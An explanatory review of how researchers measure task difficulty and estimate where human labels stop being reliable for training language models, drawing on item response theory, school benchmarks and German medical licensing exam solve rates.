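# Measuring task difficulty and finding where human labels stop being reliable

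## What task difficulty and label reliability mean

Developers train language models partly on labels, which are answers or judgments that people attach to tasks. A label can be the solution to an algebra problem, a verdict that a claim is false, or a vote for the better of two summaries. People tend to label poorly the tasks where a very capable model would be most useful. One proposed solution is to collect labels only for tasks that people find easy, train on those, and rely on the model to apply what it learns to harder tasks. This requires deciding which tasks count as easy and having some evidence that people label them correctly.

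Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that PhD holders and PhD students can err on as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems with objective answers. Labels for hard problems also cost more, because each one takes longer and requires rarer expertise. They use the term "easy-to-hard generalization" for a model's performance on hard tasks after training only on easy ones.

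The experiment in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is an example of this set-up. It used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition mathematics problems, each with a difficulty level from 1 to 5. Levels 1 to 3 were the easy set, meaning the tasks on which the trainer trusts human labels and uses them. The cutoff, the difficulty above which tasks are left out of the easy set, was therefore level 3. For levels 4 and 5, the training data contained only the questions. Sun and colleagues assume in a footnote that human supervision on the easy tasks is generally of high quality. Language models wrote the worked solutions in the training data, so the experiment did not test this assumption or show how often people would get a level 3 problem right.

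Label accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing labels with reference answers, which they treat as correct when scoring, but reference answers can be wrong too. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies the task of picking which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and reports errors in both the training labels and the test answers. Three older systems gained several points after the researchers corrected only the training labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that, on most of the benchmarks it checked, most of the apparent model errors came from wrong reference answers or bad questions.

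Errors in the reference answers distort estimates of labelers' accuracy. Suppose labelers are right on 95% of tasks and, independently, 5% of the reference answers are wrong. The labels then match the reference answers only about 90% of the time, which makes the labelers look less accurate than they are. If the same misconception caused errors in both, it would have the opposite effect, because the labels and reference answers would match on tasks where both are wrong.

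### Solving, checking, and difficulty for a model

"Difficulty" can mean how hard a task is to solve, how hard a proposed answer is to check, or how hard the task is for a model. An anagram can be hard to solve but easy to check. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "ngiotuq". Its seven different letters have 5,040 possible orders, and a solver has to find the one that spells an English word. Checking the answer "quoting" only requires matching seven letters. The paper uses the number of letters as its measure of difficulty and scores anagrams from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of failure that people expect from an average person. This anagram scores about 50, a three-letter one about 18 and a sixteen-letter one about 97. Yet checking sixteen letters takes only slightly longer than checking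 seven.

Solving anagrams is slow. In *Incorporation of prior knowledge and habits while solving anagrams* (Murray, Sutter and colleagues, 2022), 29 college students had up to 210 seconds to solve each six-letter anagram, and some anagrams still went unsolved. Eye tracking showed that the students looked at most of the 30 possible ordered pairs of letters but only a small fraction of the longer combinations. They seem to have used their knowledge of English to narrow the search. Checking a solution needs no such search, because anyone can verify that it uses every letter exactly once.

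Sun and colleagues base their method on the idea that evaluation is easier than generation. This holds for anagrams because the rules of the puzzle provide a way to check an answer. It is less obvious for a multiple-choice physics question, where the only way to check an answer may be to solve the problem again. *Variation in Verification* (2025) gives some evidence of this from language models acting as checkers. The models recognised correct answers less often as problems got harder, while their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the correct answers that they wrongly rejected involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. People may fail in the same way, but these results cover only models. The difference between solving and checking matters for labeling because a label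 can be a solution or a verdict on somebody else's solution, and people may give reliable verdicts on tasks that they could not reliably solve.

A task's difficulty for a model can also differ from its difficulty for people. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people found the word "loll" 83% of the time on average, while the models missed it 98% of the time. The results for "illicit" were nearly the same. Zhou and colleagues found a milder mismatch in models released between 2020 and 2023. Those models did worse as tasks got harder for people, but their errors almost never disappeared, even on the easiest tasks.

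The first consideration in choosing an easy set is how hard the tasks are for the people who will label them. How hard they are for the model affects what the model learns from the labels.

### Proxies for difficulty

Researchers can't observe difficulty directly, so they use a difficulty proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. No single proxy captures everything people mean by "harder". Hase and colleagues, who compare seven proxies, point out that a problem may be hard because only specialists can solve it, because it takes a long time, or because solvers end up unsure of their answer. It may also be hard because equally qualified people disagree about the answer, even though they agree that there is one, or because a reliable method exists but is expensive, as with a laboratory experiment.

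| Proxy | What it measures | Available before anyone attempts the task? | Whose difficulty it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade level | The stage of schooling at which students can usually answer | Yes | Students, in the judgment of whoever assigned the grade |
| Expert rating | An expert's opinion, on a scale such as 1 to 3 | Yes | People, as the expert imagines them |
| Reasoning steps | How many intermediate results a solution combines | Only once someone has written a solution | Anyone who solves the task in that way |
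| Solve rate | The share of a stated group who answer correctly | No | The group that tried, whether people or models |
| Solve time | How long a stated group takes | No | The group that tried |
| Annotator agreement | How often people who label independently give the same label | No | The labelers, mixed with any ambiguity in the task |
| Model performance | The errors or uncertainty of one or more models | No | The models tested |

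Grade levels and expert ratings are convenient because a developer can use them to sort a large pool of tasks before paying for any labels, but they are guesses. Solve rate is much closer to what the developer wants to know, though it requires attempts and reference answers and depends heavily on who attempts the tasks. A question that 60% of physics students solve might be too hard for nearly everyone else. Agreement is attractive for tasks without reference answers because it doesn't require them, but five people can agree on the same mistake.

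Difficulty ratings for chess puzzles can account for the skill of the people who attempted them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models that learn from the labels of weaker ones, uses puzzles from the website Lichess, which treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle. Both have an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players, and a puzzle that strong players fail gets a high rating. The paper cautions that these ratings describe difficulty for people, and that puzzles easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa.

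### The Rasch model

Item response theory, the family of statistical models behind many school and admissions tests, does something similar in a more formal way. It estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together, from records of who solved what. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which *py-irt* (2022), a description of a software library for fitting these models, writes in essentially this form:

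P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Raising ability by one unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, and raising difficulty by one unit divides them by the same amount.

If a labeler has ability 1 and a task has difficulty −1, the gap is 2, so the chance of a correct label is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. The first row of the table below repeats this calculation for harder tasks. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

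| Difficulty of the task | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch model | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| With a slope of 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| With a guessing floor of 25% | 91% | 80% | 62.5% | 45% | 34% |

Both changes come from a longer formula, which *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* (2024) applies to the multiple-choice questions of a real admissions test:

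P(correct) = floor + (1 − floor) / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope controls how steeply the curve falls. With a slope of 2, this labeler's curve falls from 88% to 12% within two units of difficulty. In the Rasch model, the slope is always 1, so the same drop takes four units. A very large slope would make the drop almost vertical.

Someone who knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so accuracy levels off near 25% as questions get harder instead of falling to zero. At difficulty 3, the labeler is right 34% of the time, and nearly two thirds of those correct answers come from guessing. A raw solve rate on multiple-choice questions therefore overstates how many people knew the answer.

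All of these curves are smooth because the formula makes them smooth. Only data can settle whether human accuracy actually declines in this way.

Fitting the model normally requires reference answers, since someone has to mark each response right or wrong. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure meant to work without them. It takes the majority vote on each task as the provisional answer, estimates abilities and difficulties, uses those to revise the provisional answers, and repeats. The procedure was tested on six datasets with known true answers, and on most of them its estimates correlated highly with those from a version given the true answers. On a yes/no task, however, a crowd of able labelers and a crowd that is reliably wrong can leave exactly the same records, and the formula alone cannot distinguish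 them. The procedure handles this by starting from the majority vote, which in effect assumes that the majority is right more often than not.

A rank correlation measures how closely two difficulty measures agree on the order of the same tasks. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed orders, with 0 meaning no relation. It ignores the size of the gaps between tasks, so it can compare measures that use different units, such as school grades and Rasch difficulties.

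In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to the results of thousands of language models and compared the resulting difficulty ranking with human measures. Because the ranking comes only from model results, it describes difficulty for models only. Most of the correlations were weak. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and −0.08 in MATH.

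That result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues, who found high correlations between their human proxies and the correctness of models' answers. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because their addition problems run from one-digit sums to 100-digit ones, and almost any sensible ordering of difficulty will correlate with correctness over a range that wide. Tasks within a single school-level benchmark are much closer in difficulty.

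### Random and systematic label error

Two sets of labels can be equally accurate while the errors in one do more harm. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as survey researchers treat an answer, as a true value plus an error, and separates errors by whether they come from the task itself, a lasting tendency of the labeler, or a passing slip. In one example, a labeler marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on another, which fatigue or distraction can cause. This is a random label error, which follows no pattern and tends to average out over many examples. In another example, a labeler who lacks medical expertise always marks as false the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. That error is systematic, because it follows a pattern that a model could learn.

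Adding labelers greatly reduces random errors but can make shared errors worse. Suppose five people answer a yes/no question independently, each with a 73% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 87% of the time. If the question invites a common misconception and each person has only a 27% chance, the majority is right about 13% of the time, which is worse than a single labeler. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) makes the same point about numbers mined from scientific papers. Independent sources outvote a random error, but a systematic error repeats across sources and can become the majority, and then no purely statistical check can tell it from the truth. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), annotation errors can bias an analysis even when accuracy and agreement are both high.

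Something similar happens in training. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that improve themselves, cites earlier theory showing that label errors unrelated to the input leave the best solution unchanged, even when many labels are wrong. Errors concentrated where the model already goes wrong reinforce its mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested whether models copy their supervisors' errors, using small models in place of human labelers. In many cases, the student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, which is encouraging, but a small model's errors may be harder to imitate than a misconception that many people share.

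The same paper describes one systematic error that depends on difficulty, in which labels are right on easy tasks and wrong on hard ones. A well-placed difficulty cutoff removes most of that error from the training set, but it doesn't remove errors caused by a misconception labelers hold about the easy tasks. An easy set with 95% accurate labels is therefore much better if the other 5% are scattered slips than if they all come from one shared mistake.

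## School science and mathematics questions: difficulty measures that disagree

School questions are useful for comparing difficulty measures because a single question can have several. A science question from an American school test may come with a grade level, an expert's difficulty rating and a label for the kind of thinking it requires, and its words can be counted. Hase and colleagues gathered seven such measures across four public datasets for a training experiment, and found that the measures mostly disagree about which questions are hard.

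### Seven measures on four datasets

ARC has 4,521 multiple-choice science questions for grades 3 to 8. MMLU-STEM-5 has 1,746 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science, at high-school or college level. StrategyQA has 2,290 yes/no trivia questions that require combining facts. GSM8K has 8,792 grade-school word problems with no answer options.

| Measure | How Hase and colleagues obtained it | ARC | MMLU-STEM-5 | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
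|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade level | Grades 3 to 8 in ARC, high school or college in MMLU | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expert rating | A score from 1 to 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cognitive skill | A score from 1 to 5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Question length | Number of words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer length | Number of characters | Yes | Yes | Only separates "yes" from "no" | Yes |
| Reasoning steps | Facts or solution steps that the answer combines | No | No | Yes | Yes |
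| Loss of small models | How little probability small models give the correct answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The ARC questions came with human judgments from their original source. The cognitive skill score follows Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 scheme for classifying educational goals. The score runs from 1 (remembering a fact) through understanding, applying and analysing to 5 (evaluating). For GSM8K, the number of reasoning steps is the number in a human-written solution.

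The last measure comes from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the full version, Hase and colleagues trained each model on 5 examples, then 20, 80, 340 and 900, and recorded the probability it gave the correct answer each time. A question is hard if the average of these probabilities is low, meaning that the models need a lot of training data to get it right, or never do. Another version needs less compute because it uses the same models with no training. Hase and colleagues left out GSM8K because models of this size did so badly on it that the measure would have meant little.

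To check that the measures capture something real, Hase and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-70b, a much larger model from 2023, made more mistakes on the questions that score as harder on each measure. It did on every measure except answer length in the MMLU questions, but the size of the drop in accuracy varied widely. The figures below are for the model with a few easy examples in its prompt.

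| Measure | Easy group | Hard group | Accuracy on easy | Accuracy on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade level (ARC) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 93.7% | 89.7% |
| Expert rating (ARC) | 1 | 3 | 93.9% | 88.2% |
| Cognitive skill (ARC) | 1–2 | 4–5 | 94.7% | 85.9% |
| Grade level (MMLU-STEM-5) | High school | College | 58.0% | 53.5% |
| Reasoning steps (StrategyQA) | 1–2 | 4–5 | 75.5% | 66.2% |
| Reasoning steps (GSM8K) | 2–3 | 6–11 | 68.3% | 23.7% |

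The model's accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on questions from three or more school years later, but by almost 45 points on problems that took a few extra steps of arithmetic. Some of that difference comes from the format. The model was already near the top of the scale on ARC, where guessing scores 25%, whereas guessing scores nothing on GSM8K. Extra steps also matter because errors compound. A solver who gets each step right 86% of the time will solve about 64% of three-step problems and only 35% of seven-step ones. This should apply to people too, unless they check their work as they go.

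Hase and colleagues also computed rank correlations between the measures and describe them as fairly low. Two measures can both predict errors even if they are only weakly correlated with each other. For example, suppose half of the questions in a test have long solutions, half use rare words, and the two features are unrelated. A model might get 95% right when a question has neither feature, 85% when it has one, and 70% when it has both. For each feature, accuracy is then 90% on questions without it and 77.5% on questions with it, although the correlation between the two features is zero.

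The choice of difficulty measure therefore largely determines which questions go into an easy set. In ARC, a set of questions for grades 3 to 5 would overlap less than one might hope with a set that requires only remembering or understanding. The results don't show which set people would label more accurately. Hase and colleagues define hardness by people's ability to label correctly, but they validated the measures using a model's errors.

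### Ranking questions by which ones models get wrong

If the aim is to predict a model's errors, it may be simpler to measure them directly. Kordi and colleagues did this with their Rasch ranking, using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that runs the same tests on thousands of language models. They ranked the questions in each of six benchmarks separately, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models per benchmark. The benchmarks were ARC, GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks that were hard for earlier models) and MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries).

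The Rasch model sounds more elaborate than counting errors, but for ranking questions it often comes to the same thing. Take one question of difficulty d, and let y be 1 for each model that answered it correctly and 0 for each model that didn't. The log-probability of all the results on this question is

sum of y × (ability − d) − sum of log(1 + exp(ability − d))

The results appear only in the first sum, where the part involving d is −d times the number of correct answers. So two questions with the same number of correct answers from the same group of models get the same difficulty, whichever models solved them. The estimated abilities matter when different models attempt different questions, when someone places a new question on an existing scale, or when a longer formula gives each question its own slope.

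Kordi and colleagues tried those longer formulas and rejected them. One version lets each question cap the chance of a correct answer below 100%, so that even the most able model sometimes fails. It placed questions that no model had solved near the middle of the difficulty scale, presumably because a very low cap explains universal failure as well as extreme difficulty does. Adding a guessing floor also caused trouble, because the fit could treat an easy question as a hard one that models tend to guess correctly.

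The resulting ranking is very stable. Refitting it with a random quarter of the models gave a question order that correlated at 0.998 or higher with the original. The ranking also held for two newer models not used in the fit, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

It agrees much less well with the human proxies, and most of the rank correlations lie between −0.3 and 0.3. The table lists the highest correlations Kordi and colleagues report and the negative ones they single out. It includes two small benchmarks they left out of their main analysis: IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and GPQA-Extended, a set of graduate-level science questions.

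| Proxy | Benchmark | Rank correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH | 0.42 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | IFEval | −0.14 |
| Answer length | GPQA-Extended | −0.17 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

No proxy works well on every dataset. Answer length has both the highest and the lowest correlation in the table. Proxies based on human judgment, such as grade level and expert ratings, correlate only weakly with the models' results in every dataset that includes them, though the correlations in ARC are positive.

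Two questions illustrate the mismatch. An ARC question for third grade asks what happens to a ball rolling along the ground when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The natural answer is that the ball speeds up, but the question is in the hardest tenth for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B missed it. An eighth-grade question asks for a possible negative effect of damming a river. It is in the easiest tenth, and both models got it right. Two of its four options, more water for farms and less flooding downstream, are plainly benefits, so only two remain to choose between.

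"Easy for people" here means only that a question is labelled with a low grade level. Nobody reports how many third-graders got the ball question right. Some of Kordi and colleagues' examples of the opposite kind also look easier than their labels suggest. A college-level question describes an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another and asks for its category, and one of the options is "transferase". A postgraduate question about a coating technique with "impulse" in its name has a correct answer that mentions short pulses. Someone with no training in either field could plausibly get both right by matching words. The grade level describes the knowledge a topic normally requires, but the chance of a correct answer also depends on the options.

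### Contest ratings and newer model-based scores

Competition mathematics has its own rating scale, from the online community Art of Problem Solving (AoPS). *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings on this scale with the results of 35 language models on 2,000 questions from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. The models solved between 13% and 95% of the questions. The rank correlation between a question's rating and the models' error rate was 0.34, and it was also 0.34 with Rasch difficulty in place of the error rate, as expected from the formula.

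They then grouped the questions by rating and compared each level with the models' average accuracy on it. Averaging over many questions should remove most of the noise in individual ones, so if the ratings closely tracked difficulty for models, accuracy should fall with nearly every increase in level. The rank correlation between level and accuracy was −0.52, and they also report a coefficient of −0.511 based on comparing pairs of levels. Ten levels would give that second value if accuracy were lower on the harder level in 34 of the 45 pairs and higher in the other 11. A few levels with few questions could account for some of the reversals.

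These ratings may not come from people. Li and colleagues treat them as human-perceived difficulty but mention methods in which a language model applies the AoPS scale automatically. If a model assigned the ratings, the comparison is between what models get wrong and what a model expects people to find hard.

Li and colleagues also give two questions with different Rasch difficulties, 0.599 and 0.778, although 13 of the 35 models solved each. They attribute the difference to stronger models having solved the first question, but as shown above, a plain Rasch fit cannot account for which models solved a question. The difference more likely arose because they added 400 simulated test-takers to the 35 real ones before fitting. It is small, but it is a reason to check how a published difficulty score was calculated before using it to sort training data.

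Easy2Hard-Bench (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) builds difficulty scores from records of attempts, some by people and some by language models. According to Kordi and colleagues, where the scores depend on models, Ding and colleagues searched for a subset of models whose ranking best matched people's judgments of difficulty. When people chose the harder question in a pair, their choices also agreed better with the finished scores than with GPT-4's difficulty ratings. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants inexpensive scores that resemble human judgments. But if the method selects models for their agreement with people, that agreement is weak evidence that models and people find the same questions hard. The level of agreement between people and the unselected models would be more informative.

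More recent work has mostly stopped trying to match people. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Sun and colleagues who ran the MATH experiment in the previous section, estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. For most benchmarks they used 12 models, with up to 32 attempts per question. They chose models across the whole range of ability because it is hard to estimate the difficulty of a question that every model solves or every model fails. They object to human difficulty labels because the labels are expensive and mainly describe what people find hard, and they wanted to know what current models find hard. Their choice is reasonable for testing models, but not for choosing an easy set.

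### Noisy proxies or several kinds of difficulty

One explanation for the weak correlations is that all the proxies are noisy measures of the same underlying difficulty. If two proxies each correlate at 0.6 with true difficulty and their errors are unrelated, they will correlate with each other at only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If so, a developer could cancel much of the noise by averaging several proxies.

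The other explanation is that there are several kinds of difficulty. A question can require rare knowledge, a long calculation or careful reading, and a solver who struggles with one of these may be fine with the others. An average would then describe no particular solver very well, and a developer would need to know which kind of difficulty causes the labelers' mistakes.

Before comparing the two, it helps to allow for restricted range, which lowers correlations under either explanation. Each correlation above comes from within a single dataset, where questions tend to be close in difficulty. The effect is easy to see with height and weight, which correlate well among people in general and much less among people between 175 and 178 cm tall. For ordinary correlations, a standard formula gives the size of the effect:

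restricted correlation = r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

Here r is the correlation over the full range, and k is the share of the original standard deviation that remains in the restricted set. If human and model difficulty correlate at 0.8 over all of school mathematics, and a benchmark keeps 30% of the standard deviation in human difficulty, the correlation within that benchmark is about 0.37. Rank correlations behave similarly.

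The leaderboard uses only the level 5 problems from MATH, so the correlation of −0.08 for reasoning steps describes differences among problems that people had already placed at the same difficulty level. GSM8K problems range from two to eleven steps. The contrast between 0.49 and −0.08 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears of a real difference between the two kinds of mathematics. DeepMath also consists mainly of hard problems, which probably lowers the figure of 0.34.

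A benchmark can cover a wide range of difficulty and still have most of its questions bunched together. Sun and colleagues scaled the difficulty of each benchmark's questions from 0 to 1 and calculated how far the average question would have to move for the questions to be evenly spread. The distance was 0.164 for MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, and 0.178 for ScienceQA, a set of science questions. It was at least 0.10 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks. When questions are bunched, a tiny difference in difficulty can put two of them hundreds of places apart in the ranking, and human ratings on a scale of 1 to 3 could not reproduce that order.

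Even after allowing for range, noise could well explain the disagreement. A grade level records when schools usually teach a topic, so it is only a rough guide to the difficulty of any one question. Expert ratings on a three-point scale produce very many ties. The noise would have to be in these human measures, though, because the models' difficulty ranking hardly changes when three quarters of the models are removed.

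There is also some evidence that difficulty for models is close to a single quantity, at least in mathematics. Li and colleagues hid a fifth of their results and used the Rasch model to predict them. Given one correct and one incorrect hidden result, it assigned a higher probability of success to the correct one about 90% of the time. A single number per question should have done worse if some models were good at geometry and bad at algebra while others were the reverse. This is a fairly weak test, though, because much of the success may reflect the large gap between the best and worst models.

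Noise and restricted range don't easily explain two findings. The first is the correlation of −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, not reliably below it, and with 12,032 questions, chance would typically move the figure by about 0.01. One possible cause is that MMLU-Pro mixes subjects. In physics the correct option may be a short number that takes a long calculation to reach, while in the humanities it may be a whole sentence that a well-read solver recognises. Answer length would then be a sign of the subject and a poor measure of how hard a question is within that subject.

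The other finding comes from Li and colleagues, who trained a model to rewrite mathematics problems to be harder for other models, then selected the rewrites that changed only the surface and not the reasoning. One original problem concerns a table tennis tournament with twice as many right-handed players as left-handed ones. The rewrite labels the two numbers R and L and includes the equation R = 2L. If anything, this helps a human reader, because it sets up the first equation. Qwen2.5-72B solved the original but failed the rewrite, although the answer to both is 36.

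Across all such pairs, accuracy fell from 80% to 69% on problems that had been easy for models, from 69% to 56% on medium ones and from 63% to 44% on hard ones. Li and colleagues assumed that the rewrites were no harder for people but did not test this. They had also trained the rewriting model to make other models fail, so the drops are larger than ordinary rewording would cause. The experiment still suggests that some of a question's difficulty for models comes from features of the wording that most people would not notice.

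Together, noise and restricted range probably explain most of the weakness of the correlations, and a component of difficulty that is specific to models explains some of the rest. Testing whether difficulty for people is one thing or several would require records of which people solved which questions, and neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues used such records.

### Why model results cannot show where human labels fail

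A model-based ranking contains no information about how people answer, although it is precise, easy to produce and available for thousands of questions at once. The rolling-ball question would have the same rank whether 95% or 40% of third-graders got it right. Choosing the easy set with a cutoff based on model results would exclude this question, even though it may be among the ARC questions that people label most reliably. It would also admit any question that is easy for models but that people get wrong.

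Large models can also share the mistakes of small ones, which makes a question look hard for reasons unrelated to its content. Hase and colleagues gave Llama-2-70b the StrategyQA questions that the small models had done worst on, with no examples in the prompt. It answered 26.9% correctly, while random guessing would get about half right. A score that far below chance suggests that the models share a bias, perhaps towards "yes" or towards "no", and there is no reason to expect human labelers to have the same one.

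More seriously, the ranking depends on the labels it would be used to check, because fitting it requires reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard. If 2% of a benchmark's reference answers were wrong and all of those questions ended up in the hardest tenth, one in five questions in that tenth would have a wrong reference answer.

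Kordi and colleagues checked for this by reading a sample of the hardest questions in each benchmark and found no sign of systematic mislabeling. In GSM8K they found five wrong labels in the hardest tenth, which holds about 132 questions, so errors in the answer key explain little of the difficulty there. A model-based ranking can help an auditor decide which questions to read first, but people had to read the questions to establish which labels were wrong. The method also misses a wrong label when models make the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key, because the question then ranks among the easiest.

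The choice of datasets limits what we can learn about labelers from these measures. Hase and colleagues point out that they needed correct answers to hard questions to score their models, so they could use only datasets that people had already labeled reliably. Such datasets largely exclude the questions on which human labels are unreliable. Finding those questions requires individual people's answers to each question, which examiners have for groups such as medical students.

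## Medical examinations and software tasks: solve rates and solve times

The German medical licensing examinations have records of this kind. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) worked with the institute that sets the examinations and obtained the official solve rate of every question. They gave the same questions to 13 language models. Students take one examination, mainly on basic science, after their second year of medical school and another, mainly on clinical practice, after their fifth. The study covers 12 rounds of each, from 2019 to 2024, with 119,878 sittings in total. Every question has five options and one correct answer. Students can challenge questions they think are faulty, and the study left out the 195 of 7,680 questions that the examiners withdrew.

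If 71% of students solve a question, a label from a randomly chosen student has a 71% chance of matching the official answer. About 5,000 students sat each examination on average, so the sampling error in a solve rate is typically less than one percentage point.

### Questions that are hard for students

Cirkel and colleagues measured each question's difficulty for models as the share of models that got it wrong, and compared this with the share of students who got it wrong. The rank correlation between the two was 0.318 on the 3,227 text-only questions of the second-year examination and 0.333 on the 3,244 text-only questions of the fifth-year examination.

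These correlations are about as weak as many of those for school questions, but here the imprecision is in the models' measure of difficulty, so noise in the human measure can't be the reason. Eleven of the 13 models got at least 94% of the second-year text questions right. Even if no two of them missed the same question, all eleven must have been right on at least 77% of the questions. Among those questions, any differences in model difficulty can come only from the other two models, which answered each question once. A ranking with so many ties can't follow the students' ranking closely, so the two kinds of difficulty probably agree somewhat better than 0.32 suggests, though it's hard to say how much.

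The extremes are more informative, so the table compares the questions that at most 30% of students solved with those that at least two of ten strong models missed.

| | Second-year examination | Fifth-year examination |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only questions | 3,227 | 3,244 |
| Average solve rate among students | 71.2% | 74.7% |
| **Questions that at most 30% of students solved** | 128 | 197 |
| Average solve rate on these | 22.1% | 19.4% |
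| GPT-5.4's accuracy on these | 99.2% | 95.9% |
| **Questions that at least two strong models missed** | 93 | 323 |
| Average solve rate on these | 55.8% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4's accuracy on these | 84.9% | 79.9% |
| **Questions in both groups** | 12 | 40 |

On the hardest questions, students did about as well as random guessing, which would get 20% right. If students who don't know the answer guess evenly among the five options, a 30% solve rate means that only one student in eight knows it.

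Wrong options are rarely equally tempting. When the solve rate is below 20%, the four wrong options receive more than 80% of the answers, so at least one of them must be more popular than the correct one. Taking the most common answer then produces a wrong label, however many students vote. The fifth-year group's average solve rate is 19.4%, so this must happen on some of its questions and probably happens on many.

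A very low solve rate could also mean that the official answer is wrong. The four models whose scores Cirkel and colleagues report for these questions gave the official answer to 93% to 99% of them, which is evidence against this. The models might have learned the answers from exam-preparation material, but three models whose training data ended between the spring and autumn examinations of 2024 did not do clearly worse on the autumn one. It seems the students were usually wrong, and training one of these models on their answers would probably make it worse.

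Few questions belong to both hard groups, although the overlap is larger than expected by chance, which would be about 4 questions in the second-year examination and 20 in the fifth-year one. Cirkel and colleagues showed five language models ten questions from each group and asked them to describe the difference. In the fifth-year examination, the questions that only students found hard seemed to need recall of narrow facts, such as a particular test or standard drug. Those that only models found hard were more often about choosing the right next step for a patient, sometimes with a legal or administrative aspect. This is weak evidence because no person checked the descriptions, but it fits the idea that rare knowledge is a bigger obstacle for people than for models.

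Images have the opposite effect. In the second-year examination, the students' average solve rate was 71.2% on text-only questions and 64.3% on questions with an image. Claude Opus 4.6's solve rate fell from 99.3% to 82.5%. The students' error rate was about 1.2 times as high on questions with an image, and the model's was 23.5 times as high.

### A solve rate belongs to a group of people

A solve rate depends on both the question and the people who attempt it. Yaneva, North and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty* about 667 retired questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which they released for a prediction competition. Solve rates are comparable across questions only if equivalent groups attempted them. The German averages of 71% and 75% can't show which examination is harder, because the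 students who sat the later one had three more years of training.

The Rasch model illustrates how much a question's solve rate can depend on the group tested. If a typical student has a 30% chance of solving a question, its difficulty is about 0.85 units above that student's ability. Someone two units more able has a 76% chance, and someone three units more able has a 90% chance. The same question could therefore be far outside the easy set for students but close to qualifying for specialists.

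That calculation assumes that a single number describes a person's ability, which is doubtful for specialists. A cardiologist may answer almost any question about heart rhythm but have forgotten the biochemistry that second-year students have just revised. A developer who hires specialists therefore can't estimate their solve rates by raising all the student rates by the same amount. Testing a sample of the actual labelers on a sample of the tasks would be safer.

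Yaneva and colleagues describe their examinees as highly able and motivated, with a professional licence at stake. People with the same training who are paid per label might be less careful.

### Predicting solve rates in advance

Collecting attempts is expensive, so it would help to predict a question's solve rate before anyone tries it. Experts could estimate it, but Bulut, Gorgun and Tan (2024), in *Item Difficulty and Response Time Prediction with Large Language Models*, cite four studies published between 1983 and 2014 as evidence that experts' estimates are not consistently reliable. This is also a reason to be cautious about the expert ratings in school datasets.

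The competition on the American medical questions tested whether software could do better. Teams received 466 questions with their difficulty, measured as a rescaled solve rate, and had to predict the difficulty of the other 201. The best of the 17 teams had a root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error size) of 0.299, compared with 0.311 for a baseline that ignored the content of the questions. The winner's squared error was only about 8% lower than the baseline's. Bulut and colleagues report that 15 of the 43 entries beat the baseline.

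Their own entry shows how easily a developer could be misled. Its error was a promising 0.253 on about 70 questions they had set aside for testing, but 0.318 on the official test questions, slightly worse than the baseline.

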